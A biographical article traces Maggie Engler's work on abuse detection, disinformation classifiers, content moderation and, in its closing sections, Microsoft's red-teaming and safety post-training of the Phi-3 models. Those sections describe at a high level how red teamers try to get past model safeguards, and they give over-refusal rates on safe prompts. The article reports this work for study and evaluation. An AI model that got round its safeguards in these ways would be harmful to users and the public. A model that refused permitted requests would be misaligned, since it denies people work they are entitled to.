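# Maggie Engler: from trust and safety to red teaming and model safety at Microsoft

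## Education and work on detecting online abuse, 2014 to early 2023

Maggie Engler is a machine learning engineer who works on the safety of large language models. She studied electrical engineering at Stanford University and began her career in cybersecurity. Starting in late 2019, she spent a year detecting and measuring online disinformation for the Global Disinformation Index, a British non-profit. From October 2020 to November 2022 she built tools against spam and manipulation at Twitter. She joined the AI company Inflection AI in February 2023 and later moved to Microsoft.

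Much of this work belongs to trust and safety, which means protecting an online service's users from abuse such as fraud, harassment, spam and extremist content. Its basic tool is the classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort items into categories, such as abusive and harmless. Precision is the share of flagged items that were flagged correctly. A large language model, the kind of program chatbots run on, is trained on very large amounts of text to continue it. Red teaming means deliberately looking for ways a system could fail or be misused, so that its makers can act first.

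### Stanford and cybersecurity

Engler holds a B.S. and an M.S. in electrical engineering from Stanford, though her *CV* gives no years for them. She concentrated on signal processing, which involves extracting information from noisy measurements, and earned a notation in science communication with distinction.

Her internships were in security. In 2014 she joined a team developing a malware detector at the defence contractor Northrop Grumman, and in 2015 she worked on software to decipher deliberately obscured code at the US National Security Agency. In 2016 she helped tune a learning system at the security company Webroot. The following winter she looked for the best settings for fuzzing, a way to find bugs by feeding a program many altered inputs, at the security firm Trail of Bits.

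Her first full-time job, from July 2017 to August 2018, was at Cyence, whose platform estimated companies' exposure to cyber risk. She contributed security knowledge and built the pipelines that collected and analysed the data. She also consulted part-time for Praqtix for some months in 2018 and 2019, designing a system to project the performance of professional sports prospects.

In September 2018 she moved to Duo Security, which checks that people logging in to a company's applications are who they claim to be. Until December 2019 she worked on behavioural analytics in its research group, Duo Labs, comparing logins with patterns of normal use to spot fraudulent ones.

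### Why rare abuse is hard to detect

Duo handles more than a billion logins a month, and nearly all are harmless, according to Duo Labs' *Proactive threat hunting in Duo data*. The few bad ones can look ordinary. For instance, an attacker with a stolen password may send the account's owner approval requests, hoping the owner eventually taps "accept".

An example shows the difficulty, using invented numbers rather than figures from Duo or Engler. Of 1,000,000 logins, 100 are fraudulent. A detector catches 95 of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the 999,900 honest logins, which produces 9,999 false alarms. Its precision is 95 divided by 10,094 total alerts, or 0.94%, so an analyst would open about 106 alerts for each real fraud found.

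The detector classifies 99% of all logins correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would be right 99.99% of the time, so overall accuracy is close to useless as a measure here. Honest logins outnumber fraudulent ones by almost ten thousand to one, so even a small error rate on honest logins produces far more false alarms than frauds caught. On a billion logins a month, a 1% error rate would produce about ten million false alarms.

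A team can flag fewer honest logins in a few ways, each with a drawback. It can raise the threshold, the score above which the detector flags a login, but more fraud will slip through. It can also run a second check on the logins the detector flags. The table continues the illustration. Its middle row assumes a higher threshold that catches 80 frauds and flags one honest login in 10,000. The last row assumes a second check that is as accurate as the first detector and makes its mistakes independently.

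| Detector (invented figures) | Frauds caught, of 100 | Honest logins flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original setting | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Stricter threshold | 80 | 100 | 44% |
| Original setting plus second check | 90 | 100 | 47% |

The last row is optimistic because two checks that use the same data tend to make the same mistakes. A user who logs in from a hotel abroad on a new laptop will look unusual in both. A better second check adds new information, and the easiest way to get it is often to ask the user. Adobe's *Using User Behavior Analytics to Detect Authentication Anomalies* describes using people's feedback about flagged logins to adjust the model's weights, which helps reduce false alarms. The response to an alarm also matters, since a false alarm rate that is tolerable when honest users only have to give one extra confirmation would be absurd if every alarm locked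 an account.

### Following the money at the Global Disinformation Index

Disinformation is false or misleading content spread to deceive or cause harm. The Global Disinformation Index tries to reduce it by cutting off its advertising income. Software places most online adverts through auctions held as a page loads, so a brand may pay for space on a site that nobody at the company has looked at. The Index shares its assessments of sites with advertisers and the companies that run the auctions.

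Engler worked for the Index as a part-time consultant from September to December 2019, on projects that included estimating the advertising revenue of sites that hosted false content. She was its lead data scientist from January to September 2020. By her own account, she built up the organisation's ability to detect disinformation narratives, identify prolific publishers, and measure their advertising revenue and their reach on social media.

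The Global Disinformation Index developed its method for estimating ad revenue before Engler's consultancy began. *Tracking US$235 Million in Ads on Disinformation Domains* (2019), published in August, announced the Index's best-known figure, US$235 million a year worldwide. *The Quarter Billion Dollar Question* (2019), which the Index credited only to its staff, gave the full account a month later. The analysts started from about 20,000 web domains that other organisations had reported for disinformation and sampled just over 1,700 that several organisations had flagged. They estimated each site's monthly page views from its Alexa traffic ranking, using a curve fitted to a small number of sites with published traffic. They then multiplied the views by an assumed price of US$0.70 per thousand and scaled the total up to all 20,000 domains. To divide the money among advertising companies, they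 recorded which companies each page contacted for bids and assumed that every bidder was equally likely to win.

The Global Disinformation Index's *Research Brief* of March 2020, a later application of this method, credits Craig Fagan and Lucas Wright as authors and Engler and Wright as researchers. The researchers examined some 1,400 domains that were based in Europe or aimed at European readers, then scaled the result to an estimated 14,000. The total came to more than US$76 million a year, of which Google paid about US$48 million and the French company Criteo US$13 million. Five companies together paid 97% of the total.

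The Index called its estimate conservative, partly because the team left out money that the same articles earned inside services such as Facebook, and acknowledged that only the advertising companies know the real sums. The estimate is proportional to the assumed price. The 2019 report cited other studies with a market average as high as US$2.80, four times the figure used, which would raise the worldwide estimate from US$235 million to US$940 million. The estimate could also be too high, because the analysts extended the result from sites on watchdogs' lists to thousands of obscure domains, which probably draw fewer readers than listed sites such as the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik. The brief is better evidence that well-known advertising companies were funding listed sites, which the team documented with screenshots, than it is of the exact amount.

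In July 2020, while Engler was its lead data scientist, the Global Disinformation Index estimated that nearly 500 sites carrying coronavirus conspiracy theories together earned US$25 million a year from advertising. The announcement, *Why is ad tech paying US$25 million to COVID-19 disinfo sites?* (2020), names no researchers.

### A classifier for coronavirus disinformation

Her best-documented project from this period began on 15 June 2020, when the University of Washington opened its ten-week summer programme Data Science for Social Good. Keller-O'Donnell (2020) reported in *Data Science for Social Good launches projects on polarized voting and online disinformation* that Engler and Wright led one of the two teams. Four student fellows built the models, with technical guidance from Noah Benson and Vaughn Iverson, data scientists at the university's eScience Institute.

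The team wanted to replace keyword blocking, a crude tool that advertisers nervous about the pandemic were using to avoid every page that contained certain words. In April 2020, "coronavirus" overtook "Trump" as the word that the most brands blocked, according to the eScience Institute's *Identifying Coronavirus Disinformation on Websites*. Reliable newspapers lost income along with conspiracy sites, and a program that judged the whole article might tell them apart.

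The team first had to decide what counted as disinformation. "Defining disinformation was something that our team discussed at length," Engler told Keller-O'Donnell in *DSSG Team's Model Will ID Online Coronavirus Disinformation*. Disinformation is usually defined by intent to deceive, which is hard to judge from a page. The students therefore looked for what the Index calls adversarial narratives, which Wright described as stories that commonly use false information to sow conflict and division. The Index's list included the claim that the coronavirus was created as a bioweapon.

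The Index supplied 20,172 articles it had labelled as disinformation and 14,278 it had labelled as legitimate, all from March to June 2020. The students removed duplicates, empty entries and articles in other languages, and replaced each web link with a placeholder. They then trained a long short-term memory network, a type of neural network that processes text in sequence and retains information from earlier in the text.

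Such a network needs words as numbers, so each word is usually represented by a word embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for words used in similar ways. For one version of the model, the team made its own embeddings from more than 574,000 unlabelled coronavirus articles, according to the eScience Institute's *Methods* page. They kept these articles separate from the training articles to limit overfitting, in which a model learns the quirks of its training examples and then does worse on new ones.

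The eScience Institute's *Results* page compares the two versions on articles the team had set aside for testing, 2,420 of them disinformation and 4,685 legitimate. The basic model caught 2,274 of the disinformation articles (94%) and wrongly flagged 149 legitimate ones (3.2%). With the purpose-built embeddings, the model caught 2,268 (93.7%) and wrongly flagged 131 (2.8%). The team recommended the second version, which caught six fewer disinformation articles but wrongly flagged eighteen fewer legitimate ones. The team ran out of time to go beyond manual settings for a third model, which added features such as sentence length.

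The recommended model's precision on the test set was 94.5%, but a third of the test articles were disinformation. The share on the open web would presumably be far lower, which would reduce precision, as in the login example. If one article in a hundred were disinformation, the same error rates would give a precision of about 25%, or three legitimate articles flagged for every disinformation article flagged. The students and their advisers knew that false alarms were the greater danger. Iverson wanted a very conservative threshold because a false label could cost an innocent publisher money, while a missed article would only leave some bad information online. The team planned for people to review the classifier's decisions and for a way to dispute them.

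The test scores may also overstate how well the model would perform on unfamiliar sites. The raw collection held more disinformation than legitimate news, but the test set held almost twice as much legitimate news as disinformation. If the test set mirrors the cleaned data, cleaning removed a much larger share of the disinformation, perhaps because disinformation sites copy from one another. A filter that deletes only exact duplicates would miss copies with a few changed words, and a model trained on one copy would easily classify another in the test set. Similarly, if articles from the same website appeared in both the training and test sets, the model could classify them by the site's house style without learning anything about narratives.

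The other weakness is that the model could become outdated, because narratives about the virus changed quickly. The team advised retraining it regularly but could not say how often. They released the model as open source and expected the Index to draw on it, but the published results cover only the test set. It was a respectable prototype for four students working for ten weeks, but it did not establish that a classifier could safely be used to direct advertising money.

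### The dispute over the Index's ratings

The classifier was trained on the Index's labels, so it was based on the Index's idea of disinformation, which later became the subject of a political fight. In October 2022, the Global Disinformation Index's *Brief* (2022) previewed a review of 69 American news sites. It rated NPR, the Associated Press, the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* among the ten sites with the lowest risk, and the *New York Post*, *Reason*, the *Daily Wire* and Newsmax among the ten with the highest. Engler did not produce these ratings, as she had left the Index two years earlier and was working at Twitter.

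AllSides, a company that rates the political leanings of news outlets, objected that the Index had marked down outlets on the right while playing down false reports from outlets it favoured. It blamed a definition so broad that it covered ordinary media bias, and complained that the Index had not disclosed its reviewers' politics. The Washington Examiner's *Disinformation Inc* made much the same charge, though a source quoted by the newspaper said the Examiner was itself on the list of sites that the Index urges advertisers to avoid. AllSides places the Index on the left, with low confidence.

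The Index had argued in its October preview, before these critics wrote, that its ratings were neutral because they assess risk factors, not ideology. Three analysts independently rated the plain text of each article without the names of the outlet or the journalists. The Index also reported that 38% of the articles attacked Democrats and 38% attacked Republicans. Replying to accusations of bias the following year, the Global Disinformation Index (2023) compared advertisers to shoppers at a farmers' market, who don't have to buy from any particular stall.

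Hiding the names stops reviewers from marking down an outlet because they dislike it, but they can usually still tell an article's politics from the text. AllSides's strongest criticism is of the label "disinformation risk". *Reason* was rated high risk largely because it had published no policies on matters such as corrections and bylines, although the Index found that it mostly refrained from attacking people or groups unfairly. Few readers would guess that from the label. The label therefore claimed more than the scores supported, but this does not show that the reviewers applied their criteria differently to left and right.

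In December 2025 the US State Department barred the Index's chief executive, Clare Melford, and four other Europeans from the country, accusing them of pressuring technology companies to censor speech. Melford (2026), in *Giving Advertisers Choice is Free Market Capitalism, not Censorship*, replied that the Index cannot take down content and only informs advertisers, who have free speech rights of their own. In July 2026 the US District Court for the District of Columbia, in *CITR v Rubio* (2026), found that the visa policy behind the ban probably violates the First Amendment because it burdens speech based on viewpoint. The court suspended the policy while the case continues, as the Index reported in *A milestone for GDI’s free speech* (2026). The ruling concerned the government's conduct, and the fairness of the Index's ratings is still disputed.

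### Harvard, Twitter and the Center for New Data

While she was lead data scientist, Engler was also a fellow of Assembly, a programme at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society. The 2020 fellowship brought together seventeen people from companies, government, universities and civil society to look at disinformation from a cybersecurity perspective, according to the center's *Announcing the 2020 Assembly Fellowship Cohort* (2020). It started on 24 February with two weeks of joint study, and the fellows then split into small teams.

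They presented four projects on 14 May. The Berkman Klein Center's *[Virtual] Assembly Fellowship Project Showcase* (2020) lists the projects without naming who made them: a framework for ranking data voids, which are search terms that return little reliable material; a collection of disinformation campaigns that defenders had successfully countered; a catalogue of the incentives for spreading inauthentic content; and a database of publicly known campaigns. Engler did not work on the database, Disinfodex. Public records do not show which of the other three she worked on.

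She joined Twitter in October 2020 as a senior data scientist for platform manipulation, the use of fake, automated or coordinated accounts to distort what people see on a social network. The job combined problems from both halves of her earlier career. A fake account has to pass for a normal one, as a fraudulent login does, and it often exists to push a story, as a disinformation site does. Coordination makes detection harder, since each account in a network may look harmless until someone compares it with the others.

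Her task was to develop tools against spam, abuse and manipulation. In April 2022 she became a senior machine learning engineer. The Edgelands Institute, which made her a fellow that year, published a biography from her time at Twitter that describes her as building machine learning systems for platform integrity. Neither the biography nor her CV mentions a specific system or result, so her contribution to Twitter's defences cannot be distinguished from her colleagues'. While at Twitter she also began to teach, first at Penn State's law school and then at the University of Texas at Austin.

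Engler left Twitter in November 2022 and took a fellowship as a data scientist at the Center for New Data, a non-profit concerned with protecting democracy. She stayed until February 2023, when she joined the safety team at Inflection AI.

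## Teaching and writing on automated moderation and the misuse of generative AI

Around 2022, Engler wrote the chapter "Automated Systems and Artificial Intelligence" with Jeff Lazarus and James Gresham for the online curriculum of the Trust and Safety Professional Association (TSPA). TSPA credits the three jointly and does not specify who wrote which parts.

### Choosing a moderation tool

The chapter is about how a service enforces its rules on what users may post. A team first has to pick a tool, and TSPA's *Common Automation Models* describes the usual choices. Many services start with a blocklist, which stops posts that contain listed words, links or other items. Another common tool is hash matching, in which a program turns each file into a short string of characters, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of files moderators have already banned. With an exact hash, changing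 one pixel of an image produces a completely different string. A perceptual hash gives similar files similar strings, so it also catches resized or lightly edited copies, though an attacker can sometimes craft a harmless file that matches a banned one.

Hash matching only works on posts that resemble something in the database, so teams train a classifier to assess new posts that don't. They can also use a program to group similar accounts without any labels. This may expose a coordinated network, but people then have to investigate whether the group is doing anything wrong.

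| Tool | Good for | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Simple, clear rules | Blocks innocent uses of a listed word |
| Exact hash | Identical copies of banned files | Misses any altered copy |
| Perceptual hash | Lightly edited copies | Ignores context; attackers can force false matches |
| Classifier | New examples of a known kind of abuse | Repeats errors in its labels; goes out of date |
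| Grouping without labels | Finding unknown networks or trends | Can't tell harmful groups from harmless ones |

In the days after the March 2019 mosque attacks in Christchurch, New Zealand, Facebook removed 1.5 million copies of the attacker's video, and its systems blocked 1.2 million of them at upload, according to TSPA's *Uses of Automated Systems*. That 80% success rate counts only the copies Facebook found. Within days, users had made more than 800 different edits of the footage, and clips kept resurfacing for months. *Uses of Automated Systems* also cites YouTube's figure that automated flagging led to more than 94% of its video removals in one quarter of 2021, which likewise excludes videos that were never flagged.

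### Building, testing and running a classifier

A classifier needs labels, and the authors prefer to get them from trained moderators, who know the rules best. User reports are less reliable because many users misunderstand the rules and some report innocent people to harass them. Even experts disagree about borderline posts, so a team may collect several opinions on each post and take a vote.

Before release, the team tests the model on a chosen set of labelled examples and writes extra ones where real cases are scarce. The test should cover people whom errors are likely to hurt. Someone describing the hate speech they receive uses many of the same words as the person who sent it, so a classifier's errors can get the targets punished. A model trained mostly on English may also mistake the name of the French town of Bitche for an insult.

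The team then decides what to do with the model's scores, which run from 0 to 1. In an example from TSPA, the system automatically removes posts that score above 0.99 and sends those between 0.8 and 0.99 to human reviewers. The cut-offs depend on how many false alarms the service will accept and how many posts its reviewers can handle. In an invented example, if 10,000 posts a day fall in the middle band and each reviewer can check 500 a day, the service needs 20 reviewers. If lowering the bottom cut-off to 0.7 adds 15,000 posts a day, it needs 50.

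A score of 0.99 doesn't guarantee that 99 removals in 100 are correct. The team needs people to check a sample of the removed posts to learn how many removals were correct, and some posts that scored below 0.8 to learn how much abuse the model is missing.

Like the coronavirus classifier, a moderation model goes out of date and needs regular retraining, which has its own risks. If reviewers mostly see posts that the model already suspects, training the next version on their decisions can strengthen the model's biases. Spammers can also weaken the model's association between a word and spam by posting large amounts of harmless text that contains the word.

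A model may also produce correct results for the wrong reasons. The authors describe a spam filter that learns the address format of one prolific spammer. It works well until the spammer changes addresses, because it never learned what makes a message spam.

### Where people should decide

Automated moderation can make far more mistakes than a single human moderator before anyone notices. In March 2021, while Engler was working at Twitter, a bug there suspended users for up to 12 hours for posting the word "Memphis".

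The authors therefore want automation to act alone only when its confidence is extremely high. They want people to handle cases that depend on context, such as war footage that a human rights group posts as evidence and a terrorist group posts as propaganda. People should also handle cases that need a detailed explanation. Police who receive a report of a death threat, for example, need to know what the person did, which a classifier score doesn't show. The authors are most cautious about automating appeals and quality checks, since these exist to catch the system's errors.

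This is sound advice, but human review has problems too. Reviewers often work in a few large hubs and may share the assumptions common there. The chapter gives no error rates for machines and reviewers working together, so it is more useful as a procedure than as evidence of how well the procedure works.

### Courses and fellowships

Engler's first teaching post was at Penn State's law school, from January to May 2021. According to her CV, she developed and taught "Epochal Happenings: AI's Past, Present and Future" there with Lawton Cummings, Tom Meredith and Will Griffin. In January 2022 she became an adjunct lecturer at the University of Texas at Austin's School of Information, where she developed and taught "Introduction to Human-Centered Data Science".

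She also has a faculty profile at Georgetown University's School of Continuing Studies, though it names no course. Georgetown University's *Margaret Engler* also lists a fellowship at Yale Law School's Information Society Project and talks at TrustCon, a trust and safety conference, and MozFest, the Mozilla Foundation's festival, but gives no dates or subjects for these.

### The 2023 report on extremist misuse

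In September 2023, while Engler was at Inflection AI, the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism published her report *Considerations of the Impacts of Generative AI on Online Terrorism and Extremism*. The forum is a non-profit with more than 20 member technology companies and maintains a shared database of hashes of terrorist material. Engler wrote the report in collaboration with the forum's Red Team Working Group. She drew on news reports, security demonstrations and earlier research, and ran no experiments.

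Engler started with propaganda. In January 2023, little more than a week after the voice company ElevenLabs announced $2 million in funding, 4chan users were using its tool to make fake recordings of celebrities, including one of the actor Emma Watson reading *Mein Kampf*. Engler expected extremists to use such tools to produce many variants of the same item, which would defeat hash matching. She also expected language models to solve their long-standing shortage of skilled translators.

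Moderators benefit from the same technology, because a language model can learn to recognise a type of post from far fewer examples than older classifiers needed. But Engler noted that classification was still much worse in languages such as Urdu and Amharic than in English. An extremist group could exploit that gap, although a model that classifies Amharic text poorly will probably also generate poor Amharic.

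Her next concern was that extremists could use chatbots to recruit. They had used bots to post prewritten messages and attract followers, but a person usually had to take over once somebody replied. A chatbot could carry on the conversation itself, so a group could pursue many more people individually. In 2023 this still took some technical skill. Engler pointed out that even if a chatbot's messages read like a person's, platforms might detect the account from data about its activity, as they do with other fake accounts.

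The third risk was malware. Researchers at the security company CyberArk had managed to make ChatGPT write malicious code and then vary it, which makes it harder to detect. Engler compared this with past hacking by terrorists, which had been modest. Attackers had defaced the websites of small Australian businesses and played a pro-ISIS song on a Swedish radio station. The most prominent attack took over the US Central Command's Twitter and YouTube accounts, which Engler thought was probably due to a weak password. She judged it unlikely, for now, that AI would enable people without technical skills to exploit security flaws, since they could find the same code on forums, but she added that this could change as models improved.

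### The defences and their limits

Engler considered three kinds of defence: safeguards in the models, detection of AI-generated material, and public literacy. Developers can use feedback from people or other AI systems to train a model to resist requests for extremist content. But this doesn't change older versions that remain available or open models that anyone can run without safeguards. The far-right social network Gab was already advertising models with no hate speech filter. Engler advised planning for open models to keep getting smaller, cheaper and easier to use.

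Detection also looked weak, as OpenAI's own classifier recognised only 26% of AI-written text. The company was working on a watermark, a statistical pattern in the model's choice of words, but Engler doubted that it would survive even small edits by the user. Better detection matters most for fake recordings and images, which are harmful because they deceive people. It is less important for a call for violence, which a moderator can remove without knowing whether a person or a program wrote it.

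Engler also called for campaigns to teach people about synthetic media, but this is the least developed part of the report. She offered no evidence that such campaigns work, and her main example, Meta's policy on manipulated media, is mostly about removing posts and notifying the people who saw them. Teaching people to distrust recordings could also worsen a problem she described elsewhere in the report, that a guilty person can dismiss a genuine recording as fake.

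### How her judgements have held up

Engler's main conclusion was that the dangers of extremists using generative AI were familiar, but that the technology would make it cheaper and faster to produce propaganda, recruit people and perhaps write malware.

Lower costs can change who becomes a target of fraud. Suppose a scammer spends $5 of labour on each personal message and one message in 1,000 succeeds. Each success costs $5,000, so only wealthy victims are worth pursuing. If a language model cuts the cost to five cents a message, each success costs $50, and the same fraud becomes worth attempting on almost anyone.

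Engler returned to the subject in December 2025, in the second edition of a book with Numa Dhamani. The summary of the chapter *Misuse and adversarial attacks* describes AI as "lowering the barrier to cybercrime and enabling abuse at scale" and as cutting the cost of propaganda. Manning's questions and answers for the chapter add that attackers are moving from inventing new exploits to using proven ones faster and more cheaply. This fits her claim about economics, but it is her own later view, not an independent test of the claim.

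It also concerns criminals in general more than terrorists. A fraudster profits directly from cheaper messages, while an extremist group may lack other things, such as accounts that platforms haven't yet banned. It may also avoid commercial chatbots because the companies that run them can record conversations. The tools' low cost therefore isn't evidence that terrorists have widely adopted them, and the economic claim is better supported for fraud than for extremism.

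Engler limited her judgement about people without technical skills to the models of 2023, and it is no longer a safe guide to what an unskilled attacker can do. It was based on a comparison between a chatbot and a forum that supply the same code, which the user still has to make work in both cases. The new edition has a chapter on AI agents, which can carry out a series of steps on their own. An agent that runs code, reads the error message and tries again does part of the work that used to require skill.

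### *Introduction to Generative AI*

Dhamani is a machine learning engineer who specialises in software that processes human language. She studied physics and chemistry at the University of Texas at Austin and later taught there and at Georgetown, according to UT Austin's *Numa Dhamani*. She has also worked at Twitter and several non-profits on influence operations, which are organised attempts to manipulate public opinion. Her career overlaps with Engler's in several places, but the public record doesn't show how they came to write together.

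Dhamani gave her own reasons for writing the book in *Writing the Book on Generative AI with Numa Dhamani*, an interview with Ron Green, her colleague at the AI company KUNGFU.AI. She wanted the general public to understand what the models can and can't do, and lawyers, policymakers and executives to understand them well enough to help govern them. She distinguished deliberate abuse from accidental misuse. One of her examples was an eating disorder charity that planned to replace its helpline staff with a chatbot called Tessa, then withdrew the chatbot two days before the switch because it was recommending weight loss.

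*Introduction to Generative AI* (Dhamani and Engler, 2024) is a 336-page survey for readers with no technical background. The second edition (Dhamani and Engler, 2025) has 480 pages and adds chapters on agents and on writing prompts. Its publisher, Manning, also lists more material on reasoning models, data governance, licensing and creators' rights.

The authors treat accidental misuse as seriously as attacks. Much of it comes from hallucination, in which a model states a guess as if it were fact. They conclude that language models aren't ready to replace professionals in many industries, and that careless use could do serious harm in medicine, law and finance. They discuss having models look up information in outside sources and training them to express uncertainty.

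Training a model to express uncertainty depends on how the developer scores its answers. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing. The model learns always to guess, because guessing can't lower its score. If a wrong answer loses three points instead, a model with probability *p* of being right can expect *p* − 3(1 − *p*) points from answering. That is above zero only when *p* is more than 75%, so below that level "I don't know" scores better. The numbers are illustrative, and the method works only if the model can estimate its chances of being right reasonably well.

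Dhamani and Engler want developers to monitor for misuse and teach users about the models' limits. They also want security training to rely less on fixed rules and more on judgement, because AI lets attackers vary their methods. The second edition of their book adds a section on red teaming, which they consider an effective way to test a model's safeguards.

In the first edition, Dhamani and Engler looked beyond national laws and discussed a possible framework for a global body to govern AI. In the second, they again consider paths towards global governance. The later discussion, in Manning's *The future of responsible AI*, opens with an astronomer's 1995 article dismissing the internet as oversold. They observe that the internet went on to make government more democratic in some ways but also strengthened authoritarian rulers. The comparison is a warning against both dismissing AI and assuming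 that its effects will be mostly good.

The two have also discussed the book in public. Afroogh (2024) announced their joint talk at the University of Texas at Austin on 12 February 2024 in *Unveiling Generative AI*. In *Intro to GenAi with Numa Dhamani and Maggie Engler*, a 47-minute software podcast episode from December 2025, they talked with Wyma (2025) about copyright, watermarking, AI agents and the risks of sharing private data or company code with AI tools.

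The endorsements the publisher quotes are weak evidence of the book's quality, because many come from people with ties to the authors. Green praised the first edition, as did Daniel Rogers of the Global Disinformation Index, where Engler used to work. The second edition carries praise from Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, where Engler now works, and from Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who heads the Microsoft group that tests AI models for harmful behaviour.

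## Testing and repairing language models at Microsoft

### From Inflection AI to Copilot

Engler joined Inflection AI's safety team in February 2023. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, had launched the company the year before as a competitor to OpenAI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft appoints Inflection AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman* (2024). In March 2024 Microsoft put Suleyman in charge of its consumer AI business and hired most of Inflection's staff, as Bass reported in *Microsoft notches a win in AI arms race by hiring DeepMind's co-founder* (2024). Suleyman also took over the teams behind the Bing search engine, the Edge browser and the Copilot chatbot, according to Maginative's *Inflection AI Pivots as CEO Mustafa Suleyman Joins Microsoft*. Inflection continued with a new chief executive and a different business model.

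Engler may have joined Microsoft in that hiring, but no public record confirms it, and her CV lists nothing after Inflection. She was at Microsoft by August 2024, when *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (Haider, Perez-Becker and colleagues, 2024) listed her under the AI Red Team, which tests AI models for harmful behaviour independently of the people who train them.

Georgetown University gives her title at Microsoft AI as Member of Technical Staff and describes her job as assessing and improving the safety of language models. SXSW's *Maggie Engler*, her speaker biography for the 2025 festival in Austin, adds that she leads technical safety for consumer Copilot. The festival repeated this description for *Safety and Security in the Age of AI Autonomy* (2025), a talk she was due to give with Dhamani on 18 March 2026. Speakers supply these descriptions themselves, and hers leaves out how she and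 her colleagues divide the work.

Engler has compared this job with her old one at Twitter. In *From Tweets to Chatbots*, a proposal for the 2025 SXSW festival, she and Dhamani argued that AI companies moderate content much as social networks do, but that a chatbot is "more individual than social". Most severe harms, they wrote, require someone to spread the material as well as generate it. That is plausible for propaganda, which a social network can still remove after a chatbot has written it. It is less convincing for bad advice to a person in distress, who can be harmed in a private conversation that no outside moderator sees. The developer then has to filter the conversation or change how the model responds.

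### How the break-fix cycle works

Microsoft released the Phi-3 models in April 2024. The smallest has 3.8 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and can run on a smartphone. Anyone could download the models and run them without Microsoft's filters, a problem with open models that Engler had raised in her 2023 report. Preventing harmful responses therefore depended heavily on safety post-training, further training that teaches a model to decline harmful requests and still answer harmless ones.

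Haider and colleagues describe what Microsoft calls a break-fix cycle: repeated rounds of testing a model, finding weaknesses and retraining it to remove them. They credit 31 contributors, including 12 from the team that built the models, 17 from the AI Red Team, Engler among them, and two from the Office of Responsible AI. They don't specify who did what, so the method and its results can only be credited to the group.

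At the start of each round, the trainers took public collections of safety examples and improved them, partly by having OpenAI's GPT-4 write new answers. They also made their own examples to address problems that the red team had reported.

Next they trained the model in two steps. The first, supervised fine-tuning, uses requests paired with good answers, such as a refusal of a harmful request or a helpful reply to a harmless one. It raises the probability that the model assigns to each word of the good answer.

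The second step, direct preference optimization, uses two answers to the same request, one better than the other. It compares the model with a frozen copy made before this step. Suppose the model now finds the better answer twice as likely as the copy does, and the worse answer half as likely. The score for that pair depends on the difference between the logarithms of these two changes:

log(2) − log(1/2) = log(4)

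Training increases this difference across all the pairs, but pushes less on pairs the model already separates well. A separate setting limits how far the model drifts from the copy, which helps it keep its other skills. In both steps the trainers mixed safety examples with ordinary ones, presumably because a model trained only on dangerous requests could start refusing everything.

The trainers then compared several versions of the model, trained on different mixes of data, for both safety and general quality. In one set of tests, an AI system played a hostile user over several messages and GPT-4 graded the replies. When asked to continue harmful text, the final Phi-3 models produced content above a set severity level in 0.3% to 1% of cases, against 1.3% for Meta's Llama-3. When asked to summarise harmful text, they did so in 10% to 11.2% of cases, against 8.2% for Llama-3.

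Haider and colleagues call the Phi-3 results better than or comparable to those of the other companies' models in all five scenarios they tried. That is a little generous, because Phi-3-mini, the smallest model, strayed from the information in the prompt almost twice as much as Llama-3 did, scoring 0.60 against 0.33 on a scale where zero is best. GPT-4 also helped with both the training answers and the grading, so an error in how it distinguishes safe answers from unsafe ones could have affected both and gone unnoticed.

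The most promising versions went to the AI Red Team. In the last stage, Microsoft used the red team's findings and the test scores to identify the remaining weaknesses and decide what the next round of training should address.

### What the red team tested

The red team imagined two kinds of user. The low-skilled adversary is a typical chatbot user who asks for harmful content directly. The intermediate adversary uses publicly available methods to try to get around the model's safeguards. The team tested both scenarios with single messages and longer conversations, and ran the same tests on models from Google, Meta and the French company Mistral for comparison.

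Between them, these two attackers use the most common ways to get harmful content from a model. Neither is an expert with months to spend on an attack, so the results are weak evidence of how well the models would withstand that kind of attack.

To test more broadly, the team used PyRIT, its own open-source program, which can generate test messages, hold conversations and score the replies. People checked the scores and corrected any errors. They also conducted the intermediate adversary's longer conversations manually.

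The red team worked separately from the trainers and chose its categories of harm from Microsoft's company-wide standard for responsible AI. These categories didn't necessarily match those in the training data. The separation helps because people who have spent weeks teaching a model to refuse certain requests tend to test those requests, and may miss kinds of harm that their data left out. But the red team was only partly independent, because both teams worked for the company that wanted to release the model, and once the red team's findings entered the training data, its next test was no longer entirely new to the model.

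### How much the models improved

After several rounds, the Phi-3 models produced 75% less harmful content on average than versions without the safety training when the researchers tested both on the red team's prompts. Haider and colleagues warn that the rates of harmful answers in these tests are higher than ordinary users would see, because the red team wrote its prompts to provoke such answers.

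A 75% reduction can still leave a determined user likely to succeed. In a hypothetical case, training lowers the success rate of a harmful request from 40% to 10%. The probability that a user succeeds at least once in ten independent attempts then falls from 99% (1 − 0.6¹⁰) to 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰), a reduction of only about a third.

The comparison also can't show that the repeated rounds caused the improvement. Haider and colleagues maintain that a single round of training would have fixed far fewer problems, but they compare the finished models only with models that had no safety training. A better test would add a third model, trained once on the same amount of safety data. If it did almost as well, the benefit would have come mainly from the data. Repetition has an advantage because the red team can't report a weakness until it has a model to test, but the published figures don't measure how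 much this helps.

Another doubt is whether the training data included prompts like those behind the 75% figure, since the trainers made new examples from the red team's reports and Haider and colleagues don't say that they kept the test prompts separate. If it did, the models may have learned to refuse those particular requests without responding as safely to new ones. Near-copies in the test set could have inflated the coronavirus classifier's results in the same way. The 75% figure is good evidence that Microsoft could repair faults it had already found, but weaker evidence that the repairs extended to other faults.

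### Refusing too much

A model can avoid harmful answers by refusing to answer, so the trainers also measured how often it refused harmless requests. They used XSTest, a public set of 200 unsafe prompts that a model should refuse and 250 safe ones that it should answer. The table converts the published rates into numbers of prompts.

| Model | Unsafe prompts refused, of 200 | Safe prompts refused, of 250 |
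|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 150 | 58 |
| Phi-3-small | 193 | 66 |
| Phi-3-medium | 158 | 31 |
| Llama-3 (Meta) | 163 | 6 |
| Gemma (Google) | 191 | 54 |
| Mistral | 8 | 2 |

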